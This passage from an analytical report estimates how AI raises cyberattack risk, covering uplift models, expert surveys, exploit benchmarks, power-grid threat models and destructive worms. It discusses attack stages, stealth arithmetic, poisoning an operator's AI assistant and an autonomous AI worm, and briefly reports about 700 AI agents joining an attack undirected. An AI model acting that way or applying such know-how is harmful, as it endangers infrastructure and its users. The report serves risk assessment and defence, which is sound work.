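None of these trials included anyone like an OC4 or OC5 actor, and a trial that did would be hard to run. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate uplift at every level instead. They described nine types of attack and calculated the expected annual damage from each as

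damage = number of actors × attacks per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the stage before. Modest help at every stage can therefore be worth more than perfect help at one. For example, an attacker with a 50% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 3% of the time. Making one stage certain doubles this to about 6%, while raising all five chances to 60% gives nearly 8%.

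Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The estimators judged how each factor would change if attackers had full use of an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The "state of the art" setting assumed the scores of late 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" setting assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

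The table shows the results for the state of the art.

| Attack | Actor | Chance of success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | OC1 | Higher | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with purchased logins | OC2 | Not higher | Higher |
| Breaking in to sell access to other criminals | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
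| Ransomware against large companies | OC3 | Higher | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Not higher | Lower |

Murray and colleagues found no clear correlation between an actor's capability and its uplift. The largest of the four factors behind the increase varied across the nine attacks, but it was never the number of attacks per actor. They also found no sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move on to bigger victims. The evidence for infrastructure was mixed, since more actors attacked large sites but successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

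Most of these estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the comparison across all nine attacks, Murray and colleagues asked it to play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Nine human experts also assessed one of the attacks, ransomware against small companies. On that attack, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage than Claude did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

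The two decreases look especially doubtful. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools would cause "operational friction" and might mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the calculation uses

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely value without AI is 10, with a range of 0 to 100. The mean is about 23. If Claude then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range of 5 to 20, the mean falls to about 12. AI appears to halve the risk, even though the most likely value has gone up. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

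The largest increase is also uncertain, because neither benchmark tests phishing. The nine attacks differ in target and method as well as in the attacker's skill, and only one is at OC1 and one at OC5. So the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that skill makes no difference.

### Which of those judgements are out of date

AI can now give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but Claude's earlier reasoning about sabotage of large infrastructure sites assumed that it could not. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks within two hours. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching them on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

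Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes similar work on recently patched flaws. Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of 21 flaws in the operating system's core and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited zero-days in real products.

The judgement that AI would slightly hinder top-level espionage is at least doubtful. The Chinese state-backed group GTG-1002 was using Claude to spy before Murray and colleagues published, and evidently thought its help outweighed its errors. Newer models should need less checking, though there is no good measurement of how much less.

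Other judgements have held up better. The estimators expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit how many attacks each actor made, and better exploits do not remove either limit. It is still unclear whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, since nobody seems to have repeated the nine estimates with 2026 models.

### New abilities or more attacks

The evidence that novices gain new abilities has become stronger. Anthropic says that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning. Opus 4.6, by contrast, almost never succeeded at developing exploits on its own. The account of the engineers is an anecdote from the model's developer, which did not say how often such requests failed, and software engineers at an AI company are unusually capable novices.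 But it is consistent with RAND's test with agents and involves a much harder skill than that test did.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

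The study was not an uplift trial, because it did not compare professionals working with and without the agent, but it suggests that beginners and experts would gain in different ways. A beginner who could operate ARTEMIS might get results that previously required a good professional. The one tester who beat it would gain less ability, but could run three copies for less than the cost of a colleague. General-purpose tools did worse than most of the professionals, which suggests that building a good agent still took expertise at the time. Free frameworks like ARTEX now spare attackers some of that work.

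Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that the larger change may be in the volume of attacks. Many organisations are safe from expert attackers only because there are few experts and they have better targets. A software company with 50 employees, for example, may have weak defences and still never face a skilled intruder. If AI does the slow parts of an attack, the same experts will have time to attack such companies too. Irregular does not present this as a measured effect, but the ARTEX campaigns against hundreds or thousands of organisations are consistent with it.

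On current evidence, novices probably gain the most new abilities, at least against poorly defended systems. Skilled criminals and state teams probably gain more in speed and in the number of targets they can attack. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it comes from a competition without random assignment and from cases where nobody knows what the attackers would have managed without AI. No published trial seems to have compared professional attackers working with and without a 2026 model against a defended network.

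## Why might states and other advanced actors be the main catastrophic threat?

The case for worrying most about advanced actors depends more on argument than on experiment. A catastrophic attack requires a lot, and states and the best criminal groups already have much of what is needed. AI only has to fill the gaps, and one of the biggest is skilled labour. At least one state-backed group has also spent months inside an American power company's network. The main objection is that the states most able to cause a catastrophe may have had the means for years and have mostly held back.

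### What an attack on infrastructure needs besides exploits

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that attackers would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, describes a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on generators leaves 93 million people without power. Nothing close to this has happened. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. If each customer counts as one person, the week-long American blackout would be some 12,000 times larger in person-hours.

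GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. In GovAI's view, both routes are limited by attackers' capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by a single narrow technical bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti make the same point about infrastructure attacks and espionage in general, citing a 2026 GovAI working paper by van der Merwe and Righetti. A model that wrote perfect exploits would therefore remove only one of many obstacles.

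At each target, attackers need to know which equipment matters, get from the office network to the operational technology, and understand the machines well enough to do lasting harm. The United States has more than 7,300 power plants and 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the think tank CSIS. CSIS regards the grid's size and fragmented regulation as weaknesses, and they do make it hard to defend, but they probably also mean that attackers who have studied one company's systems must repeat some of the work at the next.

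Timing also matters. *GRID-MRI* (2026) simulates attacks on a standard test grid in which nine solar plants provide 14.5% of generation. In its worst case, the attacker disconnects all nine in a coordinated sequence while winter demand is 25% above normal. *GRID-MRI* assumes this attacker has unlimited resources and does not test what the attack would require.

Staying hidden gets harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose an attacker must be inside 50 companies at once, each company has a 1% chance per month of noticing, and a single discovery exposes the whole campaign. These numbers are invented. After six months, the chance that nobody has noticed is

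0.99^(50 × 6) ≈ 5%

If AI agents cut the preparation to one week, the chance rises to about 88%. Attackers could therefore succeed with less patience than these attacks have needed, provided the agents are as stealthy as human hackers. The agents that Google has observed in real attacks were less stealthy than that.

Attackers face similar obstacles in water and finance. The attacker who used Claude against the Mexican water utility never got from the office systems to the equipment. The Binance thieves needed a fake recruitment process and months of preparation.

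Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security firm Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on infrastructure. The 16,980 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan for attacking industrial systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

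This result comes from a vendor, Frenos, which has a commercial interest in alarming utilities. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them. It also supplied the information the models used, so the test did not measure whether they could gather intelligence on the target. Their plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos itself said the tests did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The results suggest that general knowledge of industrial systems is no longer scarce, but they provide little evidence about the other work an attack requires.

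AI could also weaken the argument that attackers need many separate intrusions. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks that arise when infrastructure operators adopt AI themselves. In one hypothetical case, a grid company uses a vendor's AI assistant that consults manuals and incident reports. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, without needing to break into the control system. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, and an operator under time pressure accepts it.

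An attacker would still need knowledge of the grid to devise a harmful instruction that an engineer would believe. But if many utilities bought the same AI assistant, one compromise could reach all of them, as the tampered M.E.Doc software reached many companies in Ukraine. There is no publicly known case of an attack on a grid by this method. If such assistants become common, though, GovAI's "dozens to hundreds of targets" may overstate the number of separate break-ins required.

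### Why partial help goes further in capable hands

The value of help at one stage of an attack depends on how well the attacker performs at the others:

gain in chance of success = improvement at one stage × chance of completing all the other stages

If AI raises the chance of producing a working exploit from 50% to 90% in a five-stage attack, a state team with a 90% chance at each of the other four stages goes from a 33% chance of overall success to 59%. An amateur with a 20% chance at each of those four stages goes from 0.08% to 0.14%. These figures are again invented, but in this example the same help raises the state team's chance of success by about 400 times as many percentage points.

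Amateurs' numbers probably wouldn't make up the difference for attacks on infrastructure, though in principle they could, since there are far more than 400 amateurs for every state team. Most amateurs lack the same things, such as a way to reach the control network, so having more of them try would add little chance of success.

Advanced actors' advantage over amateurs shrinks as AI helps with more stages of an attack. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* concludes that better AI will greatly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with every step that limits the rate, defenders benefit less than attackers, and the increase does not provoke a response such as retaliation. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a collaboration of more than 100 experts and 30 countries, said that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By November, however, Google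 had found a system that went from a patch to a break-in without human help, and Astra had taken over AISI's hardened network. Those attacks were on websites and a simulated office network, so they did not require the knowledge of pumps and transformers that amateurs lack.

Advanced actors also depend less on AI companies' willingness to give them access to models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes that a skilled criminal can use the best agents, through a developer's service or on his own machines, and build them into a pipeline that runs from finding flaws to making money. A well-funded state can also train its own model for hacking or try to steal a frontier model's parameters. Its model may be somewhat worse than the best commercial one, but it would still be useful to the state team in the example above, because the team needs help at only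 one stage.

### Ten people doing the work of a hundred

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes skilled labour as the main limit on the volume of attacks and says that frontier AI is removing that limit. The OC levels allow a rough estimate of how much work AI would have to do for an OC3 group to carry out an OC4 operation. An OC4 operation takes 100 people working for a year, or 1,200 person-months. An OC3 group has ten people for several months. If "several" means three to six, that is 30 to 60 person-months, at most a twentieth of the labour an OC4 operation takes.

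| Share of the work AI does | Human work left | Time for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 person-months | 10 years |
| 80% | 240 person-months | 2 years |
| 90% | 120 person-months | 1 year |
| 95% | 60 person-months | 6 months |

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002's operation. If AI did the same share of an OC4 operation, ten people could finish it in one to two years, at best as fast as the larger team. This estimate is probably optimistic, given the doubts about Anthropic's figure. To keep to its usual schedule, the ten-person group would need AI to do at least 95% of the work.

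Money would not be the obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network cost $168, so an OC3 group's $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs if the group could get a comparable model without safeguards. Managing that many runs may not be the obstacle either. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, although they had one target and GovAI's scenario has dozens.

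Much of an OC4 team's work is harder for AI to take over because it happens away from a keyboard. RAND's definition includes people who recruit human sources and carry out physical operations. If they account for 30% of the labour, 360 person-months remain even when AI does everything else, and ten people would need three years to complete them. An OC4 team can also draw on legal cover and intercepted communications, which a gang cannot get by working faster.

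An OC3 group with excellent AI would probably reach OC4 in some kinds of attack but not others. It might steal from many cloud customers at once or build a destructive worm, but it would struggle with a target that requires an insider or years of access. Even this partial rise could matter, because there are many more groups at OC3 than at OC4. If a tenth of the 100 to 1,000 OC3 groups reached OC4, they would add 10 to 100 to the 10 to 50 already there.

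An OC4 state trying to reach OC5 faces a labour gap of similar size, since an OC5 operation's 1,000 people, working for two or three years, do 20 to 30 times as much work as an OC4 team. The state already has spies, legal cover and communications intercepts, but it would still lack the access that leading states have built over decades, which AI cannot replace quickly.

### Hackers already inside the grid

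The clearest public example of such access is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. ISA, an American industry body, reports that the group entered the network of a Massachusetts power utility in February 2023 and stayed there undetected until November, systematically collecting data on the utility's operational technology. Wiring diagrams and equipment settings have little commercial value to a foreign government, so it seems most likely that the group was preparing for sabotage, though ordinary espionage would look much the same from outside.

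An attacker in this position has already overcome several of the obstacles described above. The group had access, time and information about the equipment. AI could help it sort the stolen documents, work out which devices matter and write code for them. AI could also let the same staff maintain hidden access at more companies, which an attack on dozens of targets would require.

The Massachusetts case does not show that Volt Typhoon could have cut off the power, and access to one utility is far from enough to cause a national blackout. Attackers also lose their access when the victim finds it. ISA counts 1,162 cyberattacks on American utilities in the first eight months of 2024, but *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the country had still avoided a large-scale breach of the grid as of March 2026. Outsiders don't know how many other networks states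 have access to.

### States that could attack and mostly don't

Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk of a destructive worm from each class of actor with a simple product, and the same reasoning works for other attacks:

expected damage = chance of being able × chance of being willing × damage

If a leading state already has a 95% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, better AI can raise that chance by only about a twentieth, to 100%. It could raise a weaker state's chance fivefold, from 20% to 100%. The main objection to treating the strongest states as the main AI risk is therefore that AI may not make them much more dangerous than they already are.

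States hold back from destructive cyberattacks for several reasons. Such attacks invite retaliation, and a worm may spread back to the attacker or its allies. They also divert skilled people from espionage, which other states largely tolerate. Halstead and Righetti point out that a government that does want to destroy something often has better weapons. Russia's physical strikes on Ukraine's grid from late 2022 caused rolling blackouts, which its hackers had not managed in 2015 or 2016. GovAI concludes that it is unclear how making cyberattacks on grids easier for top-tier states would affect the risk outside active conflict.

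War could remove much of this restraint. A state already at war has less reason to fear starting one, and hidden access to the enemy's grid may be most useful in the first days. Cyberattacks may also let a state strike a distant country that it could not hit with missiles without risking nuclear escalation. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, says in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that an attack on an unprecedented scale is "assured", perhaps within one to five years, and names Russia as a possible culprit because it is "more desperate" than China. This is one former official's opinion, but the danger he describes depends on a state's circumstances, which can change much faster than its technical ability.

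AI may also affect governments' willingness to attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that attacks become much harder to trace when a few people control many agents. A government that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation, and so less reason to hold back. So far, though, investigators have blamed particular states for several attacks that used AI, including GTG-1002's. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-enabled cyberattacks can rival physical weapons. If governments come to agree, one of their reasons for restraint weakens, but other governments may take cyberattacks more seriously and threaten a stronger response.

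States' record of restraint is also less reassuring than it appears, because a state can cause a catastrophe without deciding to. States launched the two most expensive cyberattacks on record, and neither seems to have gone to plan. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, also harmed companies in Russia. WannaCry may have escaped before North Korea meant to release it, according to Marcus Hutchins, who found its kill switch. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous military cyberweapons create a credible path to catastrophe. An agent that chooses its own route through an enemy's networks would be even harder to confine than a worm with fixed instructions, especially where civilian and military systems depend on the same software.

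### Leading states, weaker states and criminals

The leading states at OC5 could probably do the most damage, but help from a model would probably change their peacetime behaviour the least. The risk from them comes mainly from wars, crises and operations that spread further than intended. AI would matter in a war because a state that previously had enough people for ten simultaneous operations might be able to run a hundred.

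AI could make a larger difference to second-tier states such as Iran and North Korea. They have professional hackers and official protection, and their main limits seem to be too few hackers and gaps in the expertise needed for the largest attacks. Halstead and Righetti think that rogue states worry less about diplomatic consequences. North Korea, for example, has kept stealing cryptocurrency despite repeated public accusations. These states are also militarily weaker than their main opponents, so the threat of a physical response may restrain them more than sanctions do.

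Known attacks on infrastructure by states and other advanced actors have been small. *Iranian-linked cyber attack exposes UK energy flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports that hackers linked to Iran shut down a privately owned British power plant in 2026 without disrupting the wider grid. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University says the shutdown lasted four days. A $10 billion grid attack would fall between that shutdown and a national blackout, and GovAI considers it qualitatively easier than a $100 billion attack. At the same cost per person, it would leave about 10 million people without power for a week. A rise from OC4 towards OC5 seems most likely to matter for attacks of this size.

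The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, goes further and warns that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a superweapon comparable to nuclear arms and easier to acquire. The point about acquisition is sound, since a weaker state could copy software far more easily than it could enrich uranium. The comparison of harm is much less convincing, because although a week-long blackout would kill people, even GovAI's largest scenario would do far less harm than a nuclear war.

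Criminal groups usually want money, which limits how much they gain from destruction. A ransomware gang needs a victim that can still pay, and a national emergency attracts police and intelligence services. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm released in 2008, infected about 10 million systems but never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution. That fear doesn't always deter criminals. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. Groups that can attack more victims at once could also cause a crisis without intending one.

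OC3 also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which may not care about prosecution or payment. Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has launched a major data-destroying worm, but they think one might in future. Attacking the grid would be harder for such a group than launching a worm, because even with AI it would still have to do most of the work that requires insiders and physical access. GovAI says that any AI able to help less skilled attackers carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas.

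## Why might less skilled actors become the main catastrophic threat?

Unlike an attack on a national power grid, a destructive worm may require only one thing that most hackers lack, an exploit good enough to spread it. Halstead and Righetti base their case for worrying about individuals on this difference. If a frontier model could write such exploits, tens of thousands of people working alone could attempt something like NotPetya, and a few of them would probably want to.

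Their argument mainly concerns OC2 actors, professional hackers who work by themselves. It is much weaker for casual users at OC1.

### Why the exploit is the hard part

All four features of an elite exploit help a worm. The exploit works remotely and without any action by the victim, so the worm doesn't have to wait for people to open an email, and public warnings do little to slow it. The exploit gives the worm an administrator's permissions or higher, so it can destroy backups as well as ordinary files and collect the passwords it needs to move through a company's network. The exploit works on more than 10 million systems, so the worm has enough targets to do serious damage.

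Halstead and Righetti argue that writing an exploit like EternalBlue is harder than all the other work on a destructive worm combined. Their direct evidence is thin. EternalBlue took NSA analysts nearly a year, so a team of one to five people would have spent 12 to 60 person-months on it. For the rest of WannaCry, a similar payload now sells for about $1,000, the other software was free, and the labour took 3 to 25 person-months. All of these team sizes are guesses, the ranges overlap, and the middle guesses (36 and 12 person-months) differ only by a factor of three. Far fewer people can write an elite exploit than can build a worm around one, and that is probably a bigger difference than the one in labour.

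The 2017 leak of the NSA's tools is better evidence, because it was a kind of natural experiment. Exploits that almost nobody could have written became free to download, and two destructive worms followed within about two and a half months. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains no other major worm since 2009. North Korea and Russia may have used the leaked exploits because they could not write their own, or because they were saving their own for espionage and Microsoft had already released a patch for the leaked ones. Either explanation implies that elite exploits were scarce even for states.

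The same experiment also shows that attackers need more than an exploit. Anyone could use EternalBlue in the spring of 2017, and many individuals would presumably have liked to release a destructive worm, but only states did. Individuals had perhaps three months before most systems were patched, so this was a hard test of their abilities. Still, North Korea's professionals made several mistakes in WannaCry, so the work beyond the exploit can't be trivial.

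Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it. Nobody knows how many people built it or how skilled they were. If it was one person, at least one individual could turn the leaked tools into a worm but chose not to cause harm.

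The price of elite exploits suggests that individuals can't normally write them. Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If ordinary professional hackers could write them, there would be so many sellers that the price would collapse.

Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite zero-days that investigators had caught attackers using. Their analysis, which an AI model did and nobody outside has checked, found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one independent researcher, known as Orange Tsai. He has won some of the field's top awards, so he is not a typical OC2 hacker, but his work suggests that one person can write an elite exploit without a state's money or staff. Most individuals lack the necessary skill, which a model might supply.

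### When individuals released worms

Individuals used to release large worms regularly. Halstead and Righetti rely on Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of attacks that hit many companies and, according to at least one public source, cost more than $800 million. The damage figures are unreliable, but there is independent evidence that many of the worms infected very large numbers of computers. Of the 17 worms in the dataset, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004. Individuals released three of those 13 and may have released five more.

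| Worm | Year | Released by an individual? | Systems infected | How it spread | Damaged data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Yes | About 100,000 | Email | No |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Yes | About 50 million | Email | Yes |
| Klez | 2001 | Possibly | About 7 million | Email | No |
| SirCam | 2001 | Possibly | About 2.3 million | Email | Yes, in some conditions |
| SoBig | 2003 | Possibly | More than 1 million | Email | No |
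| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Possibly | More than 75,000 | No action by the victim | No |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Possibly | About 500,000 | Email | No |
| Sasser | 2004 | Yes | 500,000 to 1 million | No action by the victim | No |

Some of these worms took little effort to write. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of about two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU and two person-months for Sasser. The creators' motives are often unclear, but some seem to have wanted to prove their skill and others to cause as much disruption as possible. Money seems a possible motive only for the creators of SoBig and MyDoom.

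Then defences improved. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular patches, and in 2004 it changed the update settings of Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Only four worms in the dataset appeared after these changes, and organised groups or states released all of them.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that individuals stopped because they lost the ability, not the interest. That is plausible, but the record offers less evidence about willingness to cause a catastrophe. Only two of the eight worms in the table damaged data, and most of the others did harm by flooding networks with traffic. Someone who would clog the internet for a few days might not wipe the files of thousands of hospitals, especially now that so many worm authors have faced criminal charges.

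### From capability to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti quantify this history with the model from the previous section, which multiplies capability, willingness and damage. They estimate capability and willingness separately for each of the five levels of attacker.

"Capability" is the chance that a randomly chosen actor at that level could make a destructive worm within a year. It has two parts, writing an elite exploit and doing everything else. "Willingness" is the chance that at least one actor at that level would release such a worm if able to. They then combine the five levels:

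chance of at least one worm = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where p₁ is capability × willingness at OC1, and so on. Multiplying this chance by the damage gives the expected damage. They do this with and without better AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. They count only the first major worm, because it might lead companies to improve their defences or inspire imitators, and they could not predict which.

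The model has no separate term for the number of actors. The number affects only the willingness term, since a group of a million people is almost certain to include someone who would release a worm. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate term might have been better.

The table gives their own median estimates, followed by those of the experts and superforecasters they surveyed. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. All the estimates assume no further progress in AI.

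| Level | At least one actor willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| OC2 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| OC3 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| OC4 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| OC5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

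All three groups agree that individuals are willing but not able, and that leading states are able. They disagree most about OC3 groups. Halstead and Righetti think criminal gangs fear the police and can make more money from targeted attacks. They know of no gang that has released a worm expecting it to cause nationwide destruction. The median superforecaster thinks it 90% likely that at least one OC3 group would release such a worm in a given year if it could. There are 100 to 1,000 of these groups, some of them terrorist organisations, so neither estimate is absurd.

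### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in two waves. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In December 2025 and January 2026, the 13 superforecasters replied again, but only 4 experts did. The willingness and capability figures above come from the second wave, so each "median expert" figure is based on four responses.

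The survey asked respondents to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti call this "Elite Exploit Uplift". Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that developers had released the models open-weight with no safeguards. This assumption is close to the worst case and did not hold for the most capable models of 2025 or 2026.

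Under that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, compared with about 12% without uplift. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, up from about 5%. NotPetya is the only such worm since 2009, which implies a rate of about 6% a year.

The risk model estimates added expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti summarise as "billions of dollars per year". This is one to ten times the historical average for large destructive worms. Each group's 90% uncertainty range covers a factor of 10 to 100. The calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders, so the estimate is too high if vendors use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws.

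Respondents also estimated total damage from all destructive worms in 2026. With the uplift, the median expert's figure rose from $15 billion to $67 billion and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the figures without the uplift implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. The rest of the survey also calls for caution, because the same people produced the other first-wave estimates, they had no chance to discuss their answers, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report.

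### Which attackers would release the worm

Halstead and Righetti report substantial disagreement about which actors would cause the added damage. A rough calculation from their published medians can help explain why. If 25% of OC2 hackers can write elite exploits, a team of ten of them has a 94% chance of including at least one who can, so it is reasonable to treat all actors at OC3 and above as able to. The next table multiplies these chances by the published estimates, in the same order as before. Halstead and Righetti did not publish this calculation, and multiplying medians gives only approximate answers.

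| Level | Chance of a worm in a year if AI writes only the exploit | Chance if AI also does the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 1.7% / 0% / 1.7% | 21% / 21% / 25% |
| OC3 | 1.3% / 3% / 45% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| OC4 | 4% / 31% / 17% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| OC5 | 3% / 34% / 5% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

If AI writes only the exploit, individuals (OC2) are never the main source of risk, because most of them can't complete the rest of the worm. If AI does the whole job, Halstead and Righetti estimate that individuals are about twice as likely to release a worm as the three higher levels combined. At $10 billion to $150 billion in damage per worm, the expected annual damage from individuals rises from $170 million–$2.6 billion to $2.1 billion–$32 billion.

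AI would probably do most of the remaining work. Halstead and Righetti point out that writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general coding ability, so a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the other. GPT-6 Astra tends to build its own tools when existing ones fail, which surprised AISI and supports this point.

Even then, individuals are the main threat only if better-organised groups hold back. The experts and superforecasters judged criminal groups the most likely source, ahead of individuals. So the conclusion that lone hackers are the greatest danger depends heavily on the paper's low estimate of how willing gangs and states are to carry out such attacks, and that estimate is made with low confidence.

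### How many people would act

The 21% estimate for OC2 may be too low, because it effectively assumes that only one willing hacker tries. If five hackers were willing in the same year and each had a 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one was able would be 76%.

A simple illustration uses the number of actors directly:

attacks per year = number of actors × share able × share of those who act each year

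There are an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 OC2 actors. If 25% of them became able to make a destructive worm, and 1 in 10,000 of those released one each year, there would be

10,000 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 0.25 attacks a year, up to 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 2.5 attacks a year

That is between 0.25 and 2.5 attacks a year. If AI helped only with the exploit, and 8% of these hackers could do the rest, the range would fall to between 0.02 and 0.2.

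The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and it can't be estimated precisely from past attacks. Halstead and Righetti calculate that individuals with destructive motives released a worm every 0.7 to 1.5 years between 1998 and 2005. If there had been a million potential attackers then, as there are at OC1 today, about one in a million would have acted each year. At that rate, 2,500 to 25,000 capable hackers would release a worm only once every 40 to 400 years. The real rate was probably higher than one in a million, because far fewer people were online in 2000 and many hobbyists could not have written a worm. But a range from several attacks a year to one in several centuries is too wide to settle the argument.

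There are other reasons to think few capable hackers would act. The survey scenario requires three months of full-time work, which is a lot of effort just to show off. A worm is also a poor way to make money. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while a broker might pay millions for the exploit alone. Selling would be less attractive if thousands of people had exploits to offer, but a thief could still use one to break into particular companies quietly.

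An attacker can cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Some survey respondents thought less skilled people were more likely to do massive damage by accident, because they target their attacks poorly. A hacker who meant to punish one company could release a worm that spread to thousands of others, as Russia's NotPetya did.

### Worms without an elite exploit

An attacker may not need an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested to Halstead and Righetti that an attacker could instead combine many weaker exploits in one worm, infect people's devices when they visit a popular website, or build a worm that uses AI to change its own code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti left these alternatives out of their estimates, but they say that such worms might become possible before AI can write elite exploits.

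In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto built a worm that uses AI in roughly this way. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reports that it looks for different weaknesses as it spreads, so patching one flaw does not stop it. It ran for seven days without human help and exploited 73.8% of a test network, according to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. Scientific American reports that the researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

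A worm like this lowers the skill an attacker needs, because ordinary flaws are much easier to find than elite ones. But a week is much longer than WannaCry needed, and would give defenders a chance to disconnect machines. The worm also needs somewhere to run its AI model. If it carries the model, it needs infected machines powerful enough to run it, and if it contacts a model elsewhere, defenders can try to block the connection.

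Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that an attacker has presumably already started building AI worms, though he saw no need to panic. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet described them as an evolution of known risks, not a new category. The most worrying development involving individual attackers would be if someone published a finished worm, as the creator of ARTEX did with that framework, because others could then use it without being able to write one.

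### How close the capability is

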